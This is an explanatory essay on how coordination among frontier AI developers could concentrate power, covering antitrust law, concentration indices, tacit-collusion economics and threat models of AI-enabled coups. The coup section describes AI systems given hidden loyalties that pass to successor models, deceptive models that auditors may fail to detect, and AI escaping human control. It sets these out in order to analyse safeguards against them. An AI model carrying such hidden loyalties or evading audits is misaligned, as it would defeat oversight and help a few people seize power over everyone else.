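# Coordination among frontier AI developers as a form of concentrated power

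## What it means for separate AI companies to act as one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. At the end of 2026, only a handful of companies do so. They are legally separate and in many respects rivals, but they can still act together by keeping their prices up, slowing their work at the same time, shutting out the same customers or pressing governments for the same rules. Legally separate companies that act as one on some matter form a bloc. On that matter, customers and governments face something close to a single company.

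Concern about coordination grows as AI systems become more capable. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argued that if AI systems become able to do any cognitive task a person can do, market concentration would probably give whoever controls those systems unprecedented economic, political and social power. Their argument is about a market dominated by a few sellers, but a bloc of companies could produce a similar result without any change in market shares, at least on matters where its members act together.

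How serious the concern is depends partly on how hard the companies compete. According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the market for AI models is "highly oligopolistic", meaning it has few sellers, but leadership changes hands often. The number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a developer typically keeps its place for only a few months. Some coordination might also be desirable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, as Moran reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety research.

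### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a private company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, but a trust and the company's co-founders jointly control it. Alphabet owns Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded, and the independent companies Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

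A company can coordinate with others only if the people who control it allow it to, so control matters more for coordination than the size of anyone's shareholding. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the commercial company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of that company after its restructuring in October 2025, but this did not give Microsoft control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a body of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. A separate company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1 per cent of the votes on other stockholder matters. Public shareholders cannot outvote the trustees or the co-founders' company. At SpaceX, Musk holds 84 per cent of the votes, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026),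 in *AI*.

A very small number of people could therefore commit several of these companies to acting together, and outside shareholders could do little to stop them. It is less clear that those people would want to cooperate. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started xAI as a competitor in 2023. According to Korinek and Vipra, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction.

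### Merger, cartel, tacit collusion and bloc

Suppose four AI companies each have a quarter of a market. They compete on price. Every few months, one offers a better model for less, and the others respond. But they take the same position on regulation. All four support the same licensing bill, with the same exemptions, and oppose the same amendments.

If the four merged, one board would set a single price and take a single position on the bill, and nobody inside the merged company would have a reason to undercut it. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US government's guidance on mergers, describes the typical effect of a merger as eliminating a competitor by bringing two market participants under common control. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI in February 2026, which Isidore reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies* (2026), did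 not reduce the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX launched rockets and satellites and had no competing model. A merger of OpenAI with Anthropic would reduce that number by one.

In a cartel, the four companies stay separate but agree to restrict competition. Their executives might meet and set a minimum price. Each company still keeps its own profits, so each has a reason to promise the minimum and then quietly offer a large customer a discount. The cartel lasts only if its members can detect and punish that kind of cheating.

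Companies can collude tacitly, without meeting or promising anything. Each of the four companies leaves its price alone because it expects the others to match any cut quickly, so a cut would win few new customers and reduce what existing customers pay. The price can stay as high as it would under a cartel, even though there is no agreement for an investigator to find.

The four companies described first, which compete on price but take the same position on regulation, are a bloc only on regulation. The word refers to the result, however the companies reached it. They may have negotiated the position in an industry association, or each may have arrived at it alone because the bill affects them all in the same way. A successful cartel is a bloc on price, and so are companies that collude tacitly.

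Outsiders cannot easily tell why companies take the same position. Four companies that oppose a costly bill may have coordinated, or they may simply have similar cost estimates. Legislators hear the same message in either case, but a coincidental agreement is likely to end once the bill changes to favour one company. If a company keeps to the common position after that position stops serving its own interests, coordination is the better explanation.

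### The matters on which companies can coordinate

Frontier developers could plausibly act as one on five matters: price, the pace of development, access to models, rules and lobbying, and dealings with the state.

So far, AI developers appear to be competing on price. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Falling prices do not prove rivalry, since the cost of running a model of given quality also fell and the index does not measure profit margins. However, Korinek and Vipra reported that, as of November 2024, prices at the leading laboratories barely covered the cost of serving customers. They compared the situation to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price reaches cost.

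Pacing means deliberately slowing the training and release of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. A company can do this alone. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace its own training and deployment for as long as it needed to be confident in its systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His September essay instead asked for a slowdown by the whole industry, in which each company's restraint would depend on what the others do.

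To coordinate on access, developers would place the same limits on who can use their strongest models. Such limits can be useful, for example to keep a model that is skilled at hacking away from criminals. But the OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A shared limit is also easily undermined if any developer at a similar level publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta did this with its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising and so lost little by giving a model away, whereas a company that sells access to its models would lose a great deal. Companies with different businesses will not easily agree on access.

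Rules and lobbying cover the laws and technical standards that developers support or oppose, and the money they spend doing so. The OECD lists lobbying among the ways dominant companies could exert undue influence on regulation. Executives' general statements are a poor guide to these positions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). His argument does not show which clauses of a particular bill OpenAI supports, or whether its rivals support the same ones.

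Developers also decide which government work to accept and on what conditions, and in early 2026 their decisions differed. The US Defense Department had begun to use Grok to analyse military intelligence databases, alongside systems such as Google's Gemini, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the terms of military use. The developers would have formed a bloc if they had all taken the same side. If every American developer had insisted on Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without an American frontier model. If every developer had accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would have been no dispute.

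Companies that are united on one of these matters may be divided on another, because the reward for breaking ranks differs. In the example of the four companies, the first to cut its price takes customers from the other three. The licensing bill would help all four if it passed, so a company gains nothing by opposing it and is more likely to be tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. Pace resembles price, since a company that keeps training while its rivals wait may come out ahead. Joint lobbying is therefore weak evidence of price-fixing, and a price war is weak evidence of political division. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could back the same bill despite their sharp commercial rivalry. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) describes them as competing directly for business customers while each tried to secure investors' money before listing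 on the stock market.

Coordination on the pace of releases would likely affect prices too. Developers lose their place at the frontier after a few months because better and cheaper models keep arriving. If they all slowed their releases together, an existing model would face fewer new competitors, and the pressure to cut its price would probably ease even if nobody had discussed prices.

### Antitrust law and the measurement of concentration

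Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, prohibits agreements, mergers and conduct that suppress competition. The first American antitrust statute is named after Senator John Sherman, who wrote of "autocrats of trade". According to Iyer's *The AI Supply Chain* (2023), Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, borrowed the phrase at an AI conference in November 2023. She was confident that existing antitrust tools could be useful against concentration in AI. The department's Antitrust Division reviews mergers in advance and prosecutes price-fixing cartels, which can bring criminal fines and prison. Tacit collusion and joint lobbying are harder to challenge under antitrust law.

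Merger review relies on a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, one squares each company's market share in per cent and adds the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, so large companies get extra weight. It is close to zero in a market of many small companies and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust Basics* compares four equal companies, which score 4 × 25² = 2,500, with one company at 97 per cent and three at 1 per cent each, which score 9,412.

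Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Older texts often give the previous threshold of 2,500. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, although the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger between companies with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

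The four equal companies already have an index of 2,500. If two of them merged, the index would rise to 3,750, and the increase of 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points would be far above the agencies' limit. If all four merged, the index would reach 10,000. If they instead stay separate and fix a common price, each still has 25 per cent of sales and the published index remains at 2,500, but customers pay what the merged company would charge for as long as the arrangement holds. If the four compete on price and act together only on regulation, 2,500 fairly describes the market for customers, but legislators are in effect dealing with one company.

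Real blocs may not reach the limit of 10,000, because members of a cartel can cheat and some companies may stay outside. If only three of the four acted together, a closer comparison would be a market with shares of 75 and 25 per cent, which scores 6,250. Shares of sales are also only a rough guide to political weight, since a small developer with good connections may have more influence in a legislature than a large one without them.

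For frontier AI, even the ordinary index is uncertain because market-share data are hard to obtain. When shares are hard to measure, the agencies may count significant competitors instead. If the eight developers at the OECD's price and performance frontier had equal sales, the index would be 1,250, well below the threshold for high concentration. If only five companies counted and their sales were equal, it would be 2,000. Neither figure shows whether the companies are acting separately.

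Companies can also act as one when they buy. A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, and sellers who have nowhere else to go must take the price that buyer offers. The Department of Justice raised this concern when it sued to stop an acquisition involving the grain traders Cargill and Continental, arguing that many American farmers would probably receive less for crops such as corn and soybeans. The closest parallel among AI developers is hiring. If the four companies agreed not to outbid one another for researchers, those researchers would in effect face a single employer. Developers can also be the sellers in such a market. If a defence ministry is the only customer for a military system, it can largely dictate terms to companies that compete for the work, but it is less able to do so if they bargain as a bloc.

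## Why several developers are thought to limit power, and when they do not

Much of the case for having several frontier developers comes from a debate about whether to have only one. Some people want the leading American projects to merge, or to join a partnership with the government, so that a single organisation trains the most capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out such a plan for the United States and its allies, and admits that the plan would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

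Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson assessed the idea that having several developers limits power in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson expect a project without rivals to have much more power than any one of several projects would. It would have resources that are now split between several projects, and no competitors with both the expertise and a commercial reason to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply. They have in mind systems far stronger than today's chatbots, so people without access would lose a great deal of influence over their own lives. The project would probably also become closely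 tied to the US government, because there is only one president and officials can work closely with one project more easily than with five.

Careful design of the project could reduce these problems. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or to invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules a weaker check on power than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while a company that stops competing loses business.

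They published their conclusion as a rough research note and wrote that it is very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad. Their best guess was "probably net bad", because of the concentration of power. They could not say how much more power a single project would have, since power might become very concentrated even with several. They also thought that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

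Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several that compete, and a bloc falls somewhere between the two. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single dominant project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else, and asks whether three rings would be safer than one. Cotton-Barratt thought they could be much safer, because several projects would compete to sell their services, which would strengthen everyone else, and could punish any project that behaved badly. But he warned that a few projects might collude and recreate something like the single ring. His essay is deliberately one-sided and sets out the dangers of centralisation without weighing them. Still, his warning applies to any argument that rests on the number of companies, because four developers limit one another's power only on matters they decide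 separately.

### How control of AI could become political power

Owning the best AI systems does not by itself give a company power over a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a sensible test for claims about such power, which is whether they explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar try to explain both in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

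Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to carry out a coup, officials can refuse to run the government afterwards, and workers can go on strike. If AI systems could do all of their jobs, a small group could seize a country without persuading anyone.

This might happen in several ways. A military might buy autonomous robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. The chief executive of a developer might order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until disloyal systems reached the armed forces. Or a few people might keep the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves, then use them to take over other people's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. An elected leader could move more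 slowly, using AI to run persuasion campaigns, watch opponents and prosecute them selectively until the legislature and courts could no longer resist.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, because other forces did not intervene. They say mature democracies have almost never had one, largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions, and they worry that AI could remove that protection.

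No one has staged a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on a proposed mechanism rather than past cases. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as cyber offence and military planning, and several of the routes to a coup also assume that governments will give such systems control of weapons. The risk depends largely on whether auditors can find hidden loyalties in AI systems. Proponents of the argument acknowledge that deliberately deceptive models were crude and easy to expose in 2025, but they expect deception to become harder to detect if one developer's technology moves far ahead of everyone else's.

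The risk is thought to be much higher with a single project, but still serious with several companies of similar ability. Having more companies reduces the risk only if particular checks work.

### Four checks and what would remove them

Several developers with systems of similar strength can counter one another's capabilities. A government can use one company's model to look for flaws or hidden loyalties in another's, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that systems from different projects could monitor each other where the stakes are high. If a single project dominates, outsiders might not know enough to audit its models, and the project's own auditing systems might share any hidden loyalties in those models.

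Developers would stop checking one another's power if they agreed not to examine or criticise one another's models. They could also remove this check unintentionally by relying on the same technology. If four contractors supply military robots but all use one developer's AI to design them, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every robot. A joint slowdown threatens this check less. Developers could still counter each other if the slowdown kept them about equally capable, but it could do harm if it preserved a leader's large advantage.

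A second protection is that customers can switch if a developer raises its prices, withdraws access or gives biased advice. Cotton-Barratt thought this bargaining power might let them demand strong evidence that a company's systems are not secretly loyal to the company. Shared limits on access would weaken this protection the most. If every developer refused the same customer, or kept its strongest models for the same small group, the customers left out could use only weaker or open-weight models. Price-fixing would do less damage, since customers would pay more but could still leave a developer they distrusted.

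However, customers can react only to what they can see, and a model's well-hidden loyalty might not affect ordinary use. Switching to a rival also works best for models on public sale. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, and a rival's public product is not equivalent to an unreleased system.

Staff can also refuse to take part in wrongdoing, which is easier if another company will hire them. An engineer who finds a hidden loyalty in a model might resign, warn others and continue a career elsewhere, or start a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did. Developers would weaken this check if they agreed not to hire one another's researchers, or had an informal understanding that none of them would employ whistleblowers.

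Automation could remove this check without any agreement between developers. At present, building a hidden loyalty into a leading model would take a lot of technical work, so somebody would probably notice. If AI systems did that work, few employees might be left to object. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a LessWrong essay, argues that outsiders could seize a heavily automated company more easily than one that needs the cooperation of its staff.

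Lastly, a would-be usurper might need the cooperation of several companies. If four developers each supply a quarter of a country's military AI, the chief executive of one controls at most a quarter of it. For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent projects. Developers would remove this protection if they supplied the military through a joint venture with one management, or if they agreed that all of them would accept whatever orders any one of them accepted. A usurper would then need to win over only one group of executives. Even without coordination, the protection is incomplete. If a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country, a quarter of an automated army might be enough too, unless the other three-quarters resisted.

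### An example with four developers

How coordination affects the risk of an illegitimate seizure of power depends on how many developers a usurper needs. Suppose there are four developers, and each has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being willing to lend its systems to a usurper, whoever that is.

If the four decide independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to help, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The chance that at least one agrees is about 34 per cent, and the chance that all four agree is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they make a single joint decision with the same 10 per cent chance, either all of them help or none does, so the chance that at least one agrees and the chance that all four agree are both 10 per cent.

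| Developers the usurper needs | Chance of getting them if each decides independently | Chance if all decide together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | 10% |
| At least two | 5.2% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.37% | 10% |
| All four | 0.01% | 10% |

With these numbers, coordination reduces the chance of usurpation only if the usurper needs just one developer. The chance then falls to less than a third of what it was. Coordination nearly doubles the chance if the usurper needs two developers, and makes it a thousand times greater if all four are needed.

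The example leaves out what the other developers do after one agrees. If the other three can resist, the usurper would still fail in many of the cases that make up the 34 per cent. If the developers jointly decided to help, no frontier developer would be left to resist. If one developer is far ahead, or is the only supplier of military AI, its agreement may be all the usurper needs. The top row fits a market with one dominant developer, and the lower rows fit a market of evenly matched rivals. Coordination therefore removes more protection when rivals are evenly matched.

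The 10 per cent figure assumes that the bloc's members follow one shared judgement. If every member had a veto and used it independently, the chance of a joint yes would fall back to 0.01 per cent. If the members always followed whichever one was most willing, it would rise to 34 per cent. A joint body with real vetoes would therefore be much safer than one where a single company led and the rest went along.

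Separate companies may also make the same decision without coordinating, because they face the same pressures. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a national emergency in which all four developers would agree to a president's request, and that each one's overall chance of agreeing is still 10 per cent. Compared with independent decisions, the chance that at least one agrees falls from about 34 to about 23 per cent, but the chance that all four agree rises from 0.01 to about 5 per cent. A president who appealed to all four in a crisis might therefore get much of what a coordinated bloc could give.

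### A bloc that dominates the state, and a state that rules through a bloc

Which safeguards work depends heavily on whether the usurper comes from the companies or from the government.

A bloc can dominate the state without a coup if its members can jointly refuse something the government needs, or obtain laws it would otherwise reject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how companies at the technological frontier could use temporary influence to shape regulation and make their position permanent. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds an economic route. If automation made most people's work less valuable and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to look after citizens and more reason to please the companies.

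Among the kinds of organisation that might build AGI, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) rates a private company as the least likely to end up ruling the world. A government can monitor a company and use its army and police to take control if the company becomes too powerful. That reasoning is persuasive for one company, but less so for a bloc. A government that seizes one of four developers can still buy from the other three while it works out how to run the one it seized. If all four resist together, the government risks losing access to every frontier model.

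A state rules through a bloc when officials use the companies to control everyone else. Officials might direct all the developers to watch the same people, deny service to the same opponents or build systems that obey the same leader. The developers need not want this and may have little choice. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the US Defense Production Act might allow a president to compel companies to accept contracts and so gain much of the control that nationalisation would bring, although how far this could go without Congress or the courts is contested.

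The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined the three largest private AI corporations gaining power from their data and selling it to a government that used it for surveillance. The companies get money and influence, the government gets information, and neither clearly controls the other. This is one person's hypothetical, but it shows why, besides who owns the systems, it would matter whether the companies could stop selling and whether the government could manage without them.

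Safeguards against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Government inspectors inside every developer would make it harder for executives to seize power, but they would also give officials access to all of them. 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* notes that a government which forces its way into AI development may become the new centre of power.

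Unity among developers also has mixed effects. If a government makes an illegitimate demand and needs only one supplier, it can approach each company until one agrees. Rivalry helps the government, since a company that refuses may lose the contract to a competitor. In the example above, the government has a 34 per cent chance of finding a willing developer but only a 10 per cent chance of persuading a bloc. Developers that had promised one another to refuse would be an obstacle. But developers used to acting together could also impose demands on an elected government, and a president who gained influence over the bloc's leaders would gain influence over all its members.

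### The reply that racing is the greater danger

Some people accept that rival developers limit one another's power but still think rivalry is the greater danger. Developers that fear losing may release systems before they understand them. They may also be unable to pause when AI reaches human level, a time Hadshar and Davidson consider especially valuable for safety work. 80,000 Hours observes that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, if only one organisation had them.

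The arithmetic of the four developers strengthens this reply. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of building a system that escapes human control, the chance that at least one does so is again 34 per cent, and here one may well be enough to cause a catastrophe. Four developers that shared test results and followed one careful procedure might do better than any of them alone. But four separate efforts also give four chances to discover a reliable way of controlling AI, and a single success could protect everyone if the company shared its method with its rivals.

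Hadshar and Davidson respond that governments may be able to regulate a race without merging the companies. They argue that competition can improve safety when developers inspect one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, or win customers who can recognise a safer product. They add that merging the American projects might encourage China to speed up and try harder to steal the merged project's models, replacing a race between companies with a more dangerous one between countries. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the only developer could itself make companies and governments more reckless.

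These answers depend on assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that regulation might fail to slow the race and that China might not respond as they expect. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, and note that many people would put it higher. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely than a coup could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar allow for this view by advising against centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

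Developers could also coordinate only on pace, as the 2026 proposals to slow development together suggest, and still compete on everything else. Hadshar and Davidson suggest one version, in which several projects continue but need approval from a central body before they train significantly more capable AI. This body would address the race directly, but it would also be a single point of control, the feature that worried Cotton-Barratt most. If it could only approve or delay training, customers could still switch developers, staff could leave and the armed forces could buy from several suppliers. If it also decided who may use the models or which company serves the military, whoever captured it would gain power over all the developers at once.

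## How rivals can avoid competing without an agreement

Rivals can sometimes hold back without any agreement, whereas a central body that approves or delays training would need an agreement to create it. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when holding back is profitable. Their theory of tacit collusion treats competition as a game that the same companies play repeatedly. In a single round, each company gains by undercutting the others, but when the rounds repeat, it must also consider how its rivals will respond in later rounds. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets out the standard version of the theory for the European Commission's competition department.

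### The basic condition

Suppose n firms sell the same product and have the same costs. In each period, say a month, every firm sets a price and customers buy from the cheapest. If the firms compete, the price falls to cost. If they all charge the same higher price, they earn a joint profit of π per period, or π/n each.

Suppose every firm keeps its price high as long as the others do, but charges cost price forever once anyone cuts. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins all the customers and earns almost all of π once, then nothing. A firm that keeps its price high earns π/n in every period.

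To compare the two, the firm needs to know how much future money is worth to it today. The discount factor, δ, measures this: a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars now. If the firm can borrow and lend at an interest rate R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R), so a rate of 10 per cent gives a discount factor of about 0.91. Staying in line is then worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

and the firm will do so if this is at least π, the gain from cheating. Dividing by π and rearranging gives

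δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the least weight a firm must put on future profit for collusion to be more profitable than cheating. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. Collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows, because each has a smaller share to protect and more of its rivals' business to take. The size of π makes no difference, because a more profitable market raises the reward for cheating and the loss from a price war by the same proportion.

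The threat to cut prices to cost also has to be believable. It is believable here because once the other firms charge cost price, a single firm cannot do better by charging more, which would lose it every customer, or less, which would lose it money. Harsher punishments, such as selling below cost for a period, would deter cheating more strongly, but they also hurt the firms that carry them out, which need some long-term reason to bear the loss.

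Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet. If the interest rate is 10 per cent a year and firms set prices once a year, eleven firms could charge the monopoly price indefinitely. But Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated it as a fact that many firms cannot collude, and one that any theory had to explain, so the formula must leave something out.

### Delay, growth and displacement

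One omission is delay. The formula assumes that rivals respond in the period after a price cut. If they take T periods, the cheater has the whole market for T periods before the price war starts, and the condition becomes

δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this result for two firms that fix their prices for T periods at a time, and the same derivation works for any number of firms. A discount factor below 1 gets smaller when raised to a higher power, so a long delay can make collusion unsustainable even if it would hold with a short one.

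Market growth helps collusion because it makes future profits larger than today's. If demand grows at a rate g per period, (1 + g)δ replaces the discount factor δ in the condition for sustaining collusion. This assumes no new firms enter, but growing markets attract entrants, which may be why competition authorities have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion.

Firms may also be driven out of the market by innovation. Suppose that in each period an innovator wipes out the existing firms with probability ρ. Firms then discount next period's profit by (1 − ρ)δ rather than δ, since they may not be there to collect it. A firm that expects to be gone soon therefore has little to lose from a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same condition when one of two existing firms makes the breakthrough and drives out the other.

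Putting the three together gives

[δ(1 + g)(1 − ρ)]ᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n

as long as the number in square brackets is below 1. Take four firms, for which the right-hand side is 0.75, and let each period be a month. With interest at about 1 per cent a month, δ is 0.99. The other figures in the table are invented to show how the condition behaves.

| Months before rivals respond | Monthly chance of losing one's place | Monthly market growth | Left-hand side | Does collusion pay? |
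|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.990 | Yes |
| 3 | 2% | 0% | 0.913 | Yes |
| 12 | 2% | 0% | 0.696 | No |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 0.707 | No |
| 12 | 2% | 1% | 0.784 | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 0.729 | No |

If rivals take three months to respond to a cheater and the risk of displacement is small, all four firms do better by keeping the price up. Collusion breaks down if the delay grows to a year, because a cheater then has the whole market for twelve months. It also breaks down, even with a quick response, if a firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing its place each month and so can expect to last about ten months. Growth of 1 per cent a month roughly cancels the interest rate, which is enough to sustain collusion when the response is slow, but not when displacement is likely.

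Ivaldi and colleagues count innovation, entry barriers and how often firms interact among the few factors that can each determine whether collusion is a serious concern. They think it unlikely to be a serious concern if new products regularly disrupt the market, whatever the other conditions.

### How firms find out about cheating

These calculations assume that rivals always discover a price cut eventually. Stigler thought that discovery was the central problem. A private discount may be disguised as better terms, and rivals must usually infer it from the business they lose, though they also lose some business by chance. In an example from *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds of a dice game and loses 20. That could be bad luck, but 400 losses in 1,000 rounds would suggest an unfair die.

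Secret discounts are harder to hide when a seller gives them to more customers. Stigler calculated that if rivals have a 1 per cent chance of learning about each discount, a seller who discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and one who discounts to 1,000 is almost certain to be found out. He therefore expected colluding firms to keep prices up for small buyers, whose orders are not worth the risk, even while they secretly discount for a few large ones.

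He also predicted that collusion would be weak where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, because rivals can't tell whether the winner of a one-off contract cut its price. He expected it to be stronger against governments that open sealed bids in public to keep officials honest, because every firm can then see what the others bid.

Sharing information makes cheating harder. In one of Stigler's calculations, ten equal sellers serve 100 customers, and nine in ten customers normally return to their usual supplier. A seller could secretly raise its sales by about 50 per cent before any one rival had good reason to suspect it. If the other nine pooled their records, that figure would fall below 30 per cent. Statistics from a trade association can have a similar effect. Ivaldi and colleagues note that figures for individual firms are more useful for detecting cheating than industry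 totals, and that even detailed figures may not help if they arrive late.

When firms cannot tell whether a rival has cheated by undercutting the high price or demand has fallen, they may have to respond to both with a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model of two firms in which demand occasionally disappears for a period. A firm that sells nothing does not know whether this has happened or its rival has undercut it. If the firms never responded to a period without sales, each would cheat, because the other could not rule out a fall in demand. So they follow every such period with a price war of fixed length, then return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance that demand disappears in a given period, a price war of two periods is long enough to deter cheating. If the chance is 30 per cent, the war must last four periods. Price wars occur in this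 model even though neither firm cheats, so a spell of low prices does not prove that firms are competing.

### Market conditions that help or hinder restraint

Entry barriers matter because high prices attract newcomers. In another model by Ivaldi and colleagues, an entrant sometimes appears for one period and forces the price down to cost, whether or not the two existing firms have kept their prices high. If the chance of entry is 50 per cent in each period, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67. As entry becomes certain, the factor approaches 1 and collusion becomes impossible.

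Collusion is easier among firms with similar costs. Suppose two firms split a market in which customers will pay up to $100, and one has a unit cost of $40 and the other $55. If both charge $100, the cheaper producer earns $60 on each sale, or an average of $30 per customer in the market. If it cheats by undercutting its rival slightly, it earns about $60 per customer until a price war starts. It can then still sell to everyone just below its rival's cost and earn about $15 per customer. It therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep colluding, compared with 0.5 if the costs were equal. If its rival's cost were above $70, it would prefer the price war. Giving the cheaper producer a larger share of sales reduces the problem, but only until the other firm is tempted to cheat. A firm with a better product at the same cost faces much the same incentives as the cheaper producer.

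Limited capacity reduces both the gain from cheating and the ability to punish it. A firm that already sells nearly all it can make gains little by undercutting its rivals, since it cannot serve the customers it would win. For the same reason, it cannot do much harm to a rival that cheats. When all firms have the same capacity, the overall effect on collusion is unclear. Unequal capacity makes collusion harder, because the larger firm has more to gain from cheating and the smaller one has less power to punish it. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues where one of two firms has twice the capacity of the other, the critical discount factor is 0.67.

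Firms that compete in several markets can use the threat of retaliation in one to sustain collusion in another. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this helps. It makes no difference if identical firms meet in identical markets, because a firm that cheats will do so everywhere at once, which raises the gain and the punishment in proportion. It can help when the markets differ. Suppose two firms have market A to themselves and share market B with a third, and all three have a discount factor of 0.62. Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 in A and 0.67 in B, so it works in A but not in B alone. The two firms can give the third 38 per cent of B, just enough to deter it from cheating, and take 31 per cent each. That share alone would not deter them from cheating in B, but each would also lose its half of A, so they do better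 by colluding in both. Ivaldi and colleagues show that this works for discount factors down to 0.6.

Airlines, which meet on many routes, provide some evidence for this effect. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* estimates that carriers with little contact do not cooperate on fares, while those that serve many of the same markets coordinate almost perfectly. The estimate depends on a model of how airlines set fares, since nobody observes cooperation directly. Firms can also collude by avoiding one another. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) shows how each firm might keep out of its rivals' territories so that they keep out of its own. Such firms have almost no contact, so little contact does not by itself show that firms compete.

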